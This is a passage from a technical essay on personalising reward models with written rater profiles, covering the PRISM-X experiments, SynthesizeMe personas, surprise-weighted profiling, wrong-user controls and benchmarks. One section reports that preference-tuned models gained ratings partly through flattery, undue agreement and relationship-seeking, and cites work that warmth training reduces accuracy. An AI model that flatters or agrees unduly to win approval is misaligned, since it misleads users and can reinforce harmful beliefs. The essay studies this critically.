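| 8 billion parameters, demographics | 57 |
| 70 billion parameters, written profile | 52 |
| 70 billion parameters, demographics | 51 |

The generic model averaged about 59 across the four kinds of conversation, so the smaller model with a written profile did about as well. The smaller prompted versions were the first choice in roughly 20% of rounds and the larger, 70-billion-parameter versions in 15%, compared with 22% for the generic model. Most of the shortfall therefore came from the larger versions. The experiment can't show whether the prompt or the model caused it, because no participant talked to a 70-billion-parameter model without personal information.

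Reply length accounts for nearly all of the prompted model's deficit in first choices and rankings, and for a little under half of its deficit in ratings. If the larger model also wrote the shorter replies, the problems of size and length may be the same problem.

The profiles failed to help even where they did no harm, and the example in the appendix suggests why. When asked how an AI should behave, a retired man in his late fifties or early sixties had written about the value of teamwork. GPT-4o read this along with his demographics and past choices, and described someone who favours informative, concise, neutral and factual replies, as most people do. It was instructed to compare the replies he had chosen with those he had rejected, but was not shown what other participants had chosen, so it could not tell how his preferences differed from the shared ones. The sample profile in the instructions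 also emphasised clarity and factuality, which may have encouraged similar descriptions.

PRISM's survey answers have a similar weakness. Chen and colleagues report that participants rated the importance of helpfulness at 90 out of 100 on average and factuality at 89. Even a participant's relative priorities did not predict how much weight they gave to length. Specific complaints were more useful, because people who had asked for shorter answers in their written feedback, even in earlier conversations, gave length less weight.

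*Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* (2026) reports that fine-tuning consistently improved models at predicting PRISM choices, but that profiles based on people's real behaviour did not meaningfully outperform synthetic ones. To fit PRISM's format, the researchers had reduced the profiles to attributes such as age, gender and place of birth, which would have removed most of what was individual about them.

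### Simulated participants miss the personal part

Researchers often test personalisation on simulated users because experiments like this one are expensive. The PRISM-X team had GPT-4o play each participant, using that person's demographics, self-description and statement about AI. When GPT-4o ranked the four transcripts from the real conversations, its overall scores for the models correlated with the human scores at 0.99. But on the comparison that matters most here, it reversed the human result and put the pooled model ahead of the personal one.

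The simulation also picked the individual participant's favourite only 40.1% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. When it held its own conversations with the models, it was right 32.3% of the time. Participants were not perfectly consistent either, but they ranked their highest-rated model first in 68.8% of rounds, well above the simulation's accuracy.

Position bias caused some of the simulation's errors. GPT-4o ranked the first transcript best 33.8% of the time and the last 15.0%. After holding the conversations itself, it ranked the first best 44.9% of the time and the last 7.2%. Real participants showed only a slight preference, for the last position. Simulation may be good enough to detect a large shared improvement, but these errors are much larger than a difference of one or two points between a pooled and a personal model.

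### What the shared gain rewards

The researchers used GPT-5.4 to score every conversation from 1 to 10 on several traits. Compared with the other two models, the tuned models scored 0.50 higher on flattery and undue agreement, 0.63 higher on *relationship-seeking* (acting like a friend and claiming shared experiences), and 0.46 higher on specificity. They were slightly less willing to take a position.

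Participants gave higher ratings to responses with more of the first three traits. With length and the other traits held constant, each additional point of specificity went with a rating 4.9 points higher, each point of flattery with 2.3 and each point of relationship-seeking with 1.1. The tuned models were rated 6.9 points higher on average than the other two. Multiplying the effects by the changes in the models gives a rough breakdown of this gain, with specificity accounting for about 2.2 points, length for 1.9, flattery for 1.1 and relationship-seeking for 0.7.

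These correlations suggest that about a quarter of the gain came from flattery and friendliness, though those traits may stand in for other things that people liked. Most of that gain is shared across raters, so a population reward model fitted to the same choices would probably score such replies highly too. A profile that asks for less flattery could therefore serve a rater better than the population model does. The personal part of the gain has the same problem, since the personal model scored highest on both traits.

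Flattery, unlike specificity, is not a plausible sign of quality. Cheng and colleagues warn that unwarranted affirmation can reinforce harmful beliefs and lead people to act on a one-sided reading of events. Flattery also tended to build up in the PRISM-X conversations, where a more flattering message from either side predicted a more flattering one from the other.

Training a model to be warm can also make it less accurate. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks whether coughing can stop a heart attack. Most models call this a hoax, but one trained to be warm might call coughing an interesting response. Follow-up experiments traced the loss of accuracy to warmth, not to fine-tuning in general.

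Two-minute conversations can't show the effects of such traits over time. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. Some chatbots received a written persona based on a survey, some received summaries of earlier conversations, and others received no personal information. Repeated contact affected how useful and competent the chatbot seemed, and how close people felt to it, more than personalisation did. *Tailored to you* also describes an earlier trial in which access to past conversations didn't make a chatbot more likeable or affect people's social or emotional health, but did make them more likely to see it as a friend than as a tool.

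## Writing a profile from what is unusual about a rater

A profile writer given only one rater's choices, as GPT-4o was for the retired PRISM participant, will mostly describe what that rater shares with other people. To find what is unusual about the rater, the writer first has to set aside the choices that a population reward model already predicts.

### Why explanations of choices come out generic

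Suppose a rater has judged ten pairs and the population model predicts seven of the choices. Those seven would support the same description of almost anyone. Only the other three are likely to reveal the rater's individual taste, and some of those will be noise. If a language model gives all ten equal attention, it will base its description on the seven ordinary choices, because they fit together more easily, and write that the rater values clear, accurate answers.

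Plausible reasons for a choice are also easy to invent. *Whose Boat Does it Float?* (Balepur, Padmakumar et al., 2025) gives the example of someone who asks what to eat tonight and prefers the answer "Pizza!" to "Go eat steak". That person may want a vegetarian option, enjoy the enthusiasm or like short answers. The researchers had nine language models describe a person who would choose the response that annotators had preferred, and then one who would choose the rejected response. GPT-4o read each description and picked the response that person would want. With descriptions by Llama 3.1 405B, it picked the intended response 91% of the time, and the rate was only 6 percentage points lower for rejected responses than for preferred ones. If a model can explain either choice almost equally well, a convincing explanation is weak evidence of why a rater made a particular choice.

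Models also fall back on what they know about people in general. *PersonaMem-v2* (2025) tested several OpenAI models on inferring preferences that users had only hinted at in past conversations. The GPT-5 versions were right 40% to 55% of the time, and accuracy across the models dropped when a user's preference went against the stereotype.

Even the needs people state for themselves are often widely shared. *Personalized RewardBench* judges responses by criteria drawn from each user's stated needs, yet reward models given no user profile pick the right response 70% to 75% of the time. Many of the criteria overlap with what most people want, such as a clear structure and practical advice.

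The resulting profiles can be almost interchangeable. In *WikiPersonas* (Tang, Akyürek and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 chose responses on behalf of 50 famous people. The small model Zephyr then wrote a profile of each person from some of their questions and chosen responses, without seeing the name. On a scale from 0 to 1, the word overlap between these profiles and reference profiles that GPT-4 had written knowing who each person was came to 0.23, against 0.22 with the reference profile of a randomly chosen person. When GPT-4 took Zephyr's place, the profiles did slightly better, at 0.29 against 0.26. Word overlap is a crude measure, but these people differed in known ways, on subjects such as politics and diet, and the profiles showed little of that.

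### Why generic descriptions feel personal

Asking raters whether a profile fits them will not reliably show whether it is specific to them. Forer (1949), in *The Fallacy of Personal Validation*, gave 39 psychology students a questionnaire about their interests and ambitions. A week later, each student received a personality sketch with their name on it. All the sketches were identical, and most of the 13 statements came from a news-stand astrology book. The students rated how well the sketch revealed their basic characteristics, from 0 to 5. The average rating was about 4.3, and only five students gave it less than 4.

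The students accepted an average of 10.2 of the 13 statements as true. All but one agreed that they tended to be critical of themselves, but only 12 agreed that some of their aspirations were unrealistic. Their ratings of the questionnaire were not significantly related to how many statements they accepted. One student accepted only five statements and gave the sketch a 2, but gave the questionnaire a 4.

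Forer explains that nearly everyone has nearly every trait to some degree, and people differ in how strongly they have each one. A statement such as "you are critical of yourself" is true of the reader but leaves out how self-critical they are compared with other people. Most readers can't make that comparison because they don't know how self-critical everyone else is. "Values accurate answers" has the same defect, because a rater can truthfully confirm it without valuing accuracy more than other raters do.

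Forer also concluded that people are more easily misled when they judge a whole sketch than when they judge each statement. *From Weights to Words* (2026) describes a procedure closer to judging each statement. After each choice, the rater sees short statements of what the preference model would infer from it, including the direction and strength of each preference, and confirms or edits them one at a time. The rater can catch a wrong explanation while they still remember the choice, but determining whether a preference is unusual requires data on other people's choices.

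### How SynthesizeMe writes a persona

SynthesizeMe, the method by Ryan and colleagues, is the best-documented attempt to turn a rater's pairs into a written profile, which they call a persona. It has three steps:

1. **Explain the choices.** A language model sees a prompt and two responses, with no information about the user. It speculates about what the user might like and guesses which response they chose. The method discards the explanation if the guess is wrong. It does this on ten random subsets of the user's training pairs and keeps the set of explanations that best helps the model predict the user's validation pairs.
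2. **Write the persona.** The model turns the surviving explanations and choices into a description of the user.
3. **Pick examples.** The model guesses again, this time with the persona. The method again keeps the best of ten sets, and the final prompt contains both the persona and these example choices.

The filter in the first step may favour choices that anyone would make, though this is an inference from the algorithm that Ryan and colleagues do not test. The model has no information about the user at this step, so it has to rely mainly on a general standard for a good response. When the user's choice departs from that standard, the model predicts it wrongly and the method discards the explanation. If Chloe picks prose over a list and the model predicts the list, that pair contributes no explanation to her persona. The prompt may sometimes hint at an unusual taste, and the third step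 can recover a surprising choice if the persona leads the model to predict it, but a persona written from ordinary choices is unlikely to do that.

Each user has too few validation pairs to correct for this. The researchers set aside 20% of each user's pairs, which is one or two of the seven pairs from the median Chatbot Arena user. With two validation pairs, ten independent attempts at guessing by coin flip would include at least one perfect score 94% of the time.

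The instruction for writing the persona can also add generic content. An automatic optimiser produced it by testing different wordings on PRISM users and keeping those whose personas most improved predictions. In the version for the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the persona must reflect the user's "need for personalized and interactive responses", their taste for contemporary approaches and their motivation to create positive change. Almost the same phrases appear in the persona that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote for one PRISM participant, whose conversations covered recipes, a television series about a football club and organised religion. Gemini probably copied them from the instruction.

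Ryan and colleagues print ten models' personas for this participant. Most describe someone who likes helpful, informative and engaging replies. The personas differ on length, where a profile could have been useful. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama model's persona, the participant likes detailed information, while in Gemini 2.5 Flash's, the participant dislikes extraneous detail.

Some of these traits are common among the personas for Chatbot Arena users. Ryan and colleagues grouped the personas by theme and placed 93 under analytical depth, 82 under structured information, 73 under accuracy and precision, and only 8 under humour. They consider the set diverse, but if it covers the benchmark's 131 Arena users, seven in ten have a persona that mentions analytical depth, so that trait does little to distinguish them.

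### What the personas add to prediction

Ryan and colleagues tested the personas on PersonalRewardBench, their filtered selection of PRISM and Chatbot Arena pairs. The last filter removed pairs on which five AI judges agreed, cutting Chatbot Arena from 3,927 pairs to 1,338 and PRISM from 26,663 to 16,705. It was meant to remove obvious choices and apparent mistakes, where a user picked a response that every judge rejected, but some of those picks may be the clearest signs of unusual taste.

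The table gives accuracy on held-out pairs with 95% intervals. An untrained judge is a language model given only a prompt. The fine-tuned models are population reward models trained on choices from the same dataset.

| Model | Information about the user | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained judge, 8B | None | 53.7 ± 4.1 | 52.8 ± 1.2 |
| Untrained judge, 8B | Persona | 57.4 ± 4.1 | 53.7 ± 1.2 |
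| Untrained judge, 8B | Persona written with the 70B model's instruction | 59.2 ± 4.1 | 55.0 ± 1.2 |
| Untrained judge, 70B | None | 56.7 ± 4.1 | 54.4 ± 1.2 |
| Untrained judge, 70B | Persona | 53.7 ± 4.1 | 53.8 ± 1.3 |
| Untrained judge, 70B | Example choices | 62.0 ± 4.0 | 57.8 ± 1.3 |
| Untrained judge, 70B | Persona and example choices | 62.0 ± 4.0 | 57.0 ± 1.3 |
| Fine-tuned, 8B | None | 68.3 ± 5.5 | 64.3 ± 1.7 |
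| Fine-tuned, 8B | Persona | 67.3 ± 5.5 | 63.1 ± 1.7 |
| Fine-tuned, 70B | None | 71.5 ± 5.1 | 63.5 ± 1.7 |
| Fine-tuned, 70B | Persona | 72.2 ± 5.3 | 64.0 ± 1.7 |

Personas alone helped the 8-billion-parameter judge but not the 70-billion-parameter one. The larger judge improved when given examples of the user's past choices, and adding a persona to those examples did not improve it further. Some information about a rater's taste may therefore be lost when a model turns the rater's choices into a written persona.

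Personas did not reliably improve the fine-tuned models' accuracy. Across three model sizes and two datasets, adding them changed accuracy by between −1.2 and +0.7 percentage points, with an average of −0.2. The intervals apply to each score separately. An interval for the difference could be narrower because both versions judged the same pairs, but accuracy rose in some comparisons and fell in others. Ryan and colleagues therefore recommend SynthesizeMe mainly for untrained judges.

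The smallest fine-tuned model, with 3 billion parameters and no information about the user, scored 69.0% on Chatbot Arena and 61.7% on PRISM, higher than every untrained Llama judge in the study, with or without a persona. The personas may therefore have helped the 8-billion-parameter judge partly by giving it information about what these users like in general. The optimisation would make this more likely, because it rewarded any instruction that improved predictions, whether or not the improvement was specific to one user.

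The personas do contain some information about their users. GPT-4o-mini compared the 70-billion-parameter model's personas with what PRISM participants had written about the AI they wanted. It rated a persona a strong match for its own user 56.1% of the time and for a random user 46% to 47% of the time, an error similar to that of Forer's students, who accepted descriptions that weren't written about them.

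Later tests give mixed results. *EpiPersona* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reran SynthesizeMe with newer models. With a 70-billion-parameter judge, SynthesizeMe raised accuracy on PRISM from 55.9% (±1.2) to 57.7% (±1.3) but barely changed it on Chatbot Arena, from 64.2% to 64.4% (±3.9 for both). Asking a large model to summarise the user's history did about as well on PRISM (58.4%) but scored lower on Chatbot Arena (61.1%). *Test-Time Personalization* (2026) used a similar persona judge to choose between news headlines in a particular author's style. The judge was right 49.9% of the time, no better than guessing, though it was a small model and success was measured by word overlap with the author's real headline.

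### Weighting choices by surprise

A profile writer can instead start from the population model's errors:

1. Score each of the rater's pairs with a population reward model fitted without that rater's choices.
2. Give each choice a *surprise* equal to 1 minus the probability that the model gave it.
3. Look for a property that the chosen responses share in the most surprising pairs, and count any pairs where the rater passed that property up.
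4. Test the property on new pairs with different prompts, preferably on another day.
5. Describe each trait that survives by comparison with most raters.
6. If none survives, leave the profile empty.

The weights follow from the additive model. When an analyst fits a rater's deviation starting from zero, each pair pulls the deviation towards the features of the chosen response in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the population model's probability for that choice. A choice with a probability of 10% has a pull of 0.90, thirty times the 0.03 of a choice with a probability of 97%.

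A rater's choice may be surprising because the population model is wrong about raters in general, rather than because of the rater's own taste. The analyst should therefore check whether other raters' choices depart from the model's predictions in the same way, and subtract their average surprise on that property from the rater's. A single choice that the model confidently mispredicted may also be a slip or a misreading, so a property must recur across the rater's surprising choices before it goes in the profile.

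A language model can still help find what the surprising pairs have in common. We should give it the population model's prediction for each pair and ask what would explain the rater's departures from those predictions. If we ask only why the rater made the choice, the model is more likely to give a generic answer.

### From ten pairs to a profile

Suppose Chloe has judged the ten pairs below. The last two columns show the probability the population model gave her choice, and the resulting surprise. The 26% for prose comes from the earlier Community Alignment estimates, and the other probabilities are invented.

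| Request | What she chose | Predicted chance | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phases of the Moon | Correct answer over a wrong one | 97% | 0.03 |
| Tax deadline | Exact date over a vague reply | 91% | 0.09 |
| Cover letter | Complete draft over a partial one | 88% | 0.12 |
| Error in a program | Working fix over general advice | 85% | 0.15 |
| Condolence message | Warm wording over curt wording | 80% | 0.20 |
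| Trip to Portugal | Detailed plan over a brief one | 70% | 0.30 |
| Back pain | Fuller answer over a shorter one | 62% | 0.38 |
| Film for tonight | Shorter answer over a fuller one | 42% | 0.58 |
| How vaccines work | Prose over a bulleted list | 26% | 0.74 |
| Choosing a laptop | Prose over a bulleted list | 26% | 0.74 |

A summary of all ten would probably describe a liking for accurate, complete and friendly answers, which the population model already predicts.

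Three misses in ten is not an unusual number. If these probabilities are right, a rater with no individual taste would have at least three misses 39% of the time. The film choice should stay out of the profile because it was close to a coin flip and she chose the fuller answer in two other pairs. The two choices of prose are more interesting because they share a property even though their subjects differ.

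Chloe's two choices of prose are still weak evidence. A typical rater would choose prose both times about 7% of the time. If an analyst checked ten separate properties with two such pairs each, half of typical raters would show at least one pattern this unusual. Based on the spread of tastes estimated from Community Alignment, the chance that Chloe preferred prose was 19% before she judged anything and is 60% after her two choices. The chance that she will pick prose next time is now 55%.

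The analyst therefore shows her six more pairs on new subjects, in which the answers have the same content and differ only in layout. She picks prose in five of the six. A typical rater would pick it at least that often only 0.6% of the time. With all eight comparisons included, the probability that she prefers prose rises to 93%, and the chance that she will pick it next time rises to 70%. That chance is lower than her raw rate of seven out of eight, or 88%, because shrinkage pulls the estimate towards the population average.

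The analyst can now write:

> This rater usually prefers prose to a bulleted list when the answers are otherwise equally good. About four in five raters prefer the list. The evidence for this rater's preference is 8 comparisons, none of which involved recipes or other step-by-step instructions.

The comparison with other raters shows how this rater differs from them, which Forer found generic descriptions fail to do. Limiting the preference for prose to equally good answers keeps a model from choosing a wrong answer because it is in prose. The note about instructions matters because a person's taste in layout may depend on the request.

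If she had picked prose in only three of the six new pairs, the probability that she preferred it would have been 57%. Her profile would then be empty or record at most that she minds prose less than most raters.

### Evidence from methods that compare people

No published study tests this whole procedure, but several methods use parts of it. *Personalizing Large Language Model Agents with Small Policy Models* (2026) has a small model learn only how a user departs from an agent's default behaviour. The reasoning is the same as for Eldagla and colleagues' deviations. A user makes few choices, and the model should not need them to learn behaviour it already has.

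*Measuring What Makes You Unique* (Qiu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to text, with a method that writes Amazon reviews in a user's style. The method retrieves eight of the user's past reviews and compares each one with reviews of the same product by up to four other people. To choose these people, it sorts the reviewers into five groups by what they wrote and takes the most central member of each group except the user's own. A language model lists the differences in writing style, emotional tone and content, then summarises them together with the user's own reviews. Because each comparison is between reviews of the same product, the product's characteristics are not mistaken for the user's.

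The method scored highest in all three product categories, but by small margins. For books, word overlap with the user's real review was 0.271 with no personal information, 0.327 with the best competing method and 0.332 with this method. Across the three categories, the lead over the best competitor was only 8% to 13% of the total gain from personalisation, so most of that gain was available without this kind of comparison.

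Choosing the other reviewers at random reduced the score for books only from 0.332 to 0.330. When the researchers removed the three headings and let the model look for any differences, the score fell to 0.324, below the best competitor. Chen, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Inference Scaling for Difference-Aware User Modeling in LLM Personalization*, argue against fixed headings because they miss some differences between users. They have a model reason at length about which headings to use.

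Qiu and colleagues also report larger gains for users whose reviews were further from the average. A method based on differences should produce this pattern, but they measured the gains against reviews written with no personal information, and an ordinary summary of the user's history might also help unusual users more. The result supports comparing raters' choices only indirectly, because writing like someone is a different task from predicting which of two answers they will choose.

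The descriptions of people who would prefer a rejected response can supply candidate traits for the third step of the procedure. Balepur and colleagues found that three doctoral students judged these descriptions about as plausible as those for preferred responses, but thought they applied to somewhat fewer people. In a dataset of memory aids for vocabulary, the typical words for people who would like the preferred aids included "step-by-step", while those for people who would like the rejected aids included "story-like" and "romantic". If a learner repeatedly chooses story-like or romantic aids that others reject, a summary of popular choices would miss that taste.

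The researchers also trained a model on both kinds of description. An AI judge found that when a user's stated needs came from a rejected response, this model met them much better than a model trained on the same choices without descriptions. But the descriptions are hypothetical accounts of what sort of person might make an unusual choice. The analyst still needs repeated choices from a particular rater to show that the rater is that sort of person.

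### When to leave the profile empty

A language model that must describe every rater will write something about each one. SynthesizeMe's basic instructions tell the model to write one to three speculations about the user behind each choice and then a persona, with no option to report that the choices reveal nothing. *EpiPersona* tells the model to identify a lasting preference that explains a choice, or to give an empty answer if it can't reasonably infer one. A separate instruction for describing preferences tells the model not to guess. Zhang and colleagues do not measure how much the empty-answer option contributes to EpiPersona's accuracy, or how often the model uses it.

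*Less Is Personal* (2026) builds a profile from a user's past records and credits it as specific to that user only if the whole profile predicts the user's text better than no profile does. The method also penalizes length, so a record that adds nothing counts against the profile.

For many raters in current datasets, an empty profile may be the best one available. The median PRISM participant made 19 comparisons, and if prose were compared with a list as often as in Community Alignment, only two or three of the 19 would be of that kind. Like Chloe's first two choices of prose, these are enough to suggest what to ask next but too few to record as a preference. An empty profile leaves the population model's predictions unchanged, while a mistaken entry such as "prefers prose" would make them worse on every pair where it changed the answer.

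## Testing whether a profile describes this rater or anyone

A profile can improve a model's predictions because it describes one rater or because it describes raters in general. To find out which, an analyst tests the rater's own profile against a generic profile and another rater's profile.

### Four comparisons

The analyst runs the same model on the same held-out pairs four times and changes only the profile. Suppose the results are these:

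| Profile the model receives | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| One profile written for the whole population | 64% |
| Another rater's profile | 63% |
| The rater's own profile | 65% |

The rater's own profile raises accuracy by 5 points compared with using no profile. The population profile raises it by 4, so writing a separate profile for each rater gains only 1 point.

A *wrong-user control*, which replaces the rater's profile with another rater's, would put the gain at 2 points, but the extra point comes from details in the other profile that are wrong for this rater. The other profile still beats no profile because much of it applies to anyone, but those details make it do worse than the population profile. This harm doesn't matter to a developer choosing between one profile for everybody and one for each person, because the developer doesn't plan to give anyone the wrong profile.

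Like the pooled baseline for a numerical model, the population profile has to allow a fair comparison. Whoever writes the individual profile should also write the population profile, using the same number of pairs, instructions and length limit, but with pairs from many raters. A reward model trained on pooled choices already contains most of the general information in a population profile, so its accuracy without a profile should be closer to 64% than to 60%.

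If the rater's own profile and the population profile lead to different predictions on 10% of pairs, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is about √(0.10/n) for n pairs. It therefore takes about 4,000 held-out pairs for a 1-point gain in accuracy to be twice its standard error.

Leaving out one of these comparisons can be misleading, as research on recommendation shows. In *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* (2026), a model used written profiles to pick out one item that a user had liked from among 99 others. It scored 0.54 when given the items' titles and 0.51 when given their descriptions, while guessing would score about 0.5. Ranking the items by overall popularity, with no information about the user, scored 0.70.

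*Textual User Taste* (2026) tested written profiles of people's taste in music. Its measure, mean reciprocal rank, is the average of 1 divided by the position of the right answer in the model's list. The score was 0.656 with no profile, 0.776 with the user's own profile and 0.477 with another user's. Replacing the user's own profile with another user's therefore lowered the score by 0.299. Of that drop, 0.120 was the loss of the benefit from the user's own profile, and the remaining 0.179, or 60%, was harm from the wrong profile.

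Adding text to a prompt can also change a model's predictions whatever the text says, so a placebo profile with no meaningful content is a useful extra check. *UXBench Pro* (Hong, Lei and colleagues, 2026) tested one on 800 pairs of responses from a Chinese AI assistant, using the users' real preferences as the right answers. The real profiles recorded seven coarse facts, such as age group, region and how often the user disliked responses. A trained reward model picked the preferred response 76.9% of the time without a profile and 81.9% with a real one. The placebo changed accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, so the model was using the information in the real profiles. The study had no population profile, though, and a description such as "well-educated adult in a major city" fits many people.

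Hong and colleagues also had the reward model compare answers that assistants had written with and without the user's profile. It scored the unpersonalised answer higher 62.5% of the time when it was not given the profile, and 54.8% when it was. Giving it a scrambled profile instead removed 57% of that drop. Hong and colleagues conclude that the match between user and profile caused the drop, but the other 43% remained with the scrambled profile.

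### Why a random swap is too easy

Another person's history differs in topic as well as taste. If Chloe asks mostly about medicine and the analyst gives the model the history of someone who asks about football, the model may do worse on her medical questions even if the two raters like the same kinds of answer.

In *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic*, Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the loss comes from topic. Their model assigned a news article to one of 15 categories using six articles from the user's history. They trained it with each user's own history, then kept the model fixed and changed the history. They also trained a separate model without any history.

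| History | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The user's own | 79.4% |
| Other users' articles, matched on category and text | 78.4% |
| A similar user's | 75.8% |
| None, hidden only during the test | 74.5% |
| A random user's | 69.2% |
| None, in training or the test | 77.1% |

Replacing a user's history with a random user's lowered accuracy by 10.1 points, but a model trained with users' own histories was only 2.3 points more accurate than one trained without any. Most of the drop therefore came from the wrong history misleading the model. Hiding the history only during the test lowered accuracy by 4.8 points, which also overstates the history's value because the model had learned to depend on having one.

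To isolate the effect of topic, the researchers replaced each history with the categories of its six articles. The user's own categories still beat a random user's by 8.7 points, which is 86% of the original gap. They then built artificial histories from other users' articles that matched each original article's category and had similar text. This reduced the gap to 0.9 points. Two methods of calculating the uncertainty gave intervals of 0.1 to 1.8 and −0.3 to 2.1. The second includes zero, so there may be no advantage left.

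The advantage was also smaller for new users. In a separate experiment, a user's own history beat a similar user's by 3.2 points for people in the training data but by only 0.65 points (−1.1 to 2.2) for people outside it. The model may have used the histories partly to identify users from the training data. When Romanova and colleagues trained a model with every user permanently assigned a similar user's history, it scored 78.9%, almost as high as with the right histories. Giving it the users' own histories then lowered its accuracy to 76.1%. It may have learned to identify each user by the borrowed history, although it could also have learned from the articles. An analyst should therefore run wrong-user controls on raters who were not in the training data.

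The study also shows that a few users can appear to benefit greatly from personalisation even when the underlying benefit is the same for everyone. A tenth of the users accounted for about half of the total effect of swapping in a random history. But simulated data in which every user had the same underlying effect looked almost identical, because each user had only about five test articles.

News categories are an imperfect stand-in for preferences, since an article's category depends little on anyone's taste. Movie tags leave more room for personal judgment, and a small test on them, with a single training run, gave a similar result. For new users, accuracy was 50.0% with their own history, 50.1% with a similar user's and 45.1% with the history hidden. Closely matched users may share tastes as well as topics, in which case the control removes some of what the analyst wants to measure.

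### Replacing one record at a time

*Less Is Personal* deals with this drawback by limiting the information used for matching. Each record in a user's history has a context, such as a news article, and an action, such as the headline the user wrote for it. For each record, the method finds three records from other users that are similar in context, relevance to the current request, length and, where available, date. It ignores the actions, because matching on them would remove the individual differences that the test is meant to find.

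The method then removes a record from the profile, puts each of the three replacements in its place, and measures how much the user's own record and each replacement raise the log-probability of the user's real text. If g stands for that gain,

specificity = max(g_own, 0) − average of max(g_replacement, 0).

If a user's own record adds 0.05 and the replacements add 0.03, 0.02 and −0.01, with the negative value counted as zero, the specificity is 0.05 − 0.05/3, or about 0.033. The other 0.017 or so comes from having anyone's record of that kind in the prompt.

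The next table shows the average gain per token of text over having no profile, across six tasks that include tagging films and writing headlines.

| Records in the profile | Gain in log-probability |
|---|---|
| The user's own | 0.041 |
| With matched replacements from other users | 0.024 |
| The user's own, with the actions shuffled between contexts | 0.018 |
| With random replacements from other users | 0.012 |
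| Another user's whole profile | 0.005 |

Random replacements lowered the gain by 0.029 and matched ones by 0.017, so about 41% of the drop from random replacement came from mismatched content. In the news experiment, that share was about 91%. The tasks may explain much of the difference, because personal style affects how someone words a headline or a tweet more than it affects an article's category.

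The matched comparison covers 87.5% of the records. The rest had no close enough match and may include the most unusual records. *Less Is Personal* also describes its result as an effect on one language model's predictions, not as a causal claim about users.

Shuffling the actions keeps the user's topics but breaks the link between each action and its context. Preference pairs allow a similar control. The analyst keeps Chloe's prompts and responses but replaces her choices with ones drawn from the population reward model's probabilities, then has the same writer produce a profile from the altered data. The new profile reflects her topics but not her taste. If it predicts her real choices as well as her real profile does, the real profile contains little information about her beyond what she asks about.

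### Scoring only the disagreements

Most pairs have an answer that nearly everyone prefers, so a profile's effect on average accuracy can be small even if it describes the rater well. An analyst might therefore measure accuracy only on pairs where the rater's choice differed from the population model's prediction. The population model gets all of these wrong by definition, so any correct prediction seems to be a success for the profile.

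Selecting the pairs where a rater departs from the population also selects noise. Suppose a rater's usual favourite matches the population's on 85% of pairs, and the rater picks their usual favourite 80% of the time. The rater will depart from the population on 29% of pairs, 12% because of taste and 17% by chance. A profile that captures the rater's taste perfectly would be right on only 41% of these departures, which is worse than flipping a coin, while a useless profile that reverses every population prediction would be right on all of them.

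Having the rater judge the selected pairs a second time solves this problem. The analyst uses the first choice only to select pairs and the second only to score the predictions. Noise in the second choice didn't affect which pairs were selected, so in this example the perfect profile is right 80% of the time, the population model 55% and the profile that reverses everything 45%. Analysts who want clear disagreements can instead keep only the pairs where the rater disagreed with the population model both times. Taste explains the disagreement in 74% of those pairs, compared with 41% of pairs selected after one judgment.

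Without repeats, the analyst can select pairs by comparing the predictions before looking at the rater's choice. If the profile reverses the population model's prediction on a fraction f of pairs and is right on a fraction a of those, then

gain in accuracy = f × (2a − 1).

The perfect profile reverses 15% of predictions (f) and is right on 80% of those (a), for a gain of 9 points. A profile that reverses 10% and is right on 55% gains only 1 point. Reporting f and a separately shows whether a profile gains little because it rarely changes a prediction or because its changes are often wrong.

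Profiles may change few predictions. In *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment*, a language model labelled training pairs with the response a given user would prefer. It chose the same response in 87.2% of pairs whether the user's profile was based on real behaviour or synthetic. The paper attributes the weak results of the models trained on those labels to this overlap.

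### Matching anonymous profiles to raters

Another test is to remove the names from the profiles and ask a model to match each profile to its rater. It works best when two raters have judged the same pair and chosen differently. The model sees the pair, the two choices and the two profiles, and decides which profile belongs to which rater.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, if raters u and v chose differently between A and B, the probability that u was the one who picked A is

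σ([d_u(A) − d_u(B)] − [d_v(A) − d_v(B)]).

The shared preference s cancels out because it makes A equally attractive to both raters. When a list is compared with prose, Ana's deviation is 1 higher for the list, and Chloe's is 2 lower. If the two disagree, the probability that Ana picked the list is therefore σ(3), or 95%. A model with accurate profiles could match each rater to their choice 95% of the time, but with profiles that mention only clarity and accuracy, it would have to guess. Ana and Ben have the same taste, so no description of their tastes could help a model tell them apart.

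*Can Large Language Models Understand Preferences in Personalized Recommendation?* (2025) uses the same idea for products. A language model reads two people's rating histories and predicts which of them would like a given item more. The item's general quality can't reveal the answer, since both people are judging the same item. *A Controlled Audit of Personal AI Memory for Rating Prediction* (2026) points out that ranking several items for one person cancels the person's leniency but not the differences in quality between items, so a model could do well just by predicting which items are generally good.

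When raters have not judged the same pairs, an analyst can adapt a method from *Self-supervised User Profile Generation for Personalization*. Ju, Qiu and colleagues (2026) train a model to write profiles and reward it based on two tests. In the first, a judge model reads a profile and has to rank that user's later activity above other users'. In the second, it reads a piece of activity and has to rank the right user's profile above the rest. A generic profile might pass the first test because it fits many people's activity, including the right user's, but it does badly on the second because other people's profiles fit the activity equally well.

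The choice of decoys matters as much here as in a wrong-user control. A judge can easily tell a chemist's profile from a linguist's, so Ju and colleagues also use profiles of people with similar histories as decoys. They penalise long profiles too, because a model could otherwise raise its score by adding general statements that seem to fit almost any activity.

With preference pairs, the judge could match raters by their prompts and ignore their choices. The analyst can check for this by hiding which response each rater chose. If the judge matches profiles just as well without the choices, the profiles identify raters by topic. A profile that matches its rater may still not be useful. "Asks about medieval music" might identify Chloe without predicting any of her choices, so the analyst still has to measure how accurately the profile predicts held-out choices.

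### Benchmarks made of personal pairs

Some benchmarks try to isolate individual preference through their choice of response pairs. *Personalized RewardBench* has 2,830 questions, each from a different user and with a list of criteria for what that user wanted from an answer. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one response that followed the criteria and one that deliberately avoided them. Human annotators rated the responses from 1 to 5. On the personal criteria, the responses written to follow them averaged 4.8 to 4.9, and the others averaged 1.4 to 1.5.

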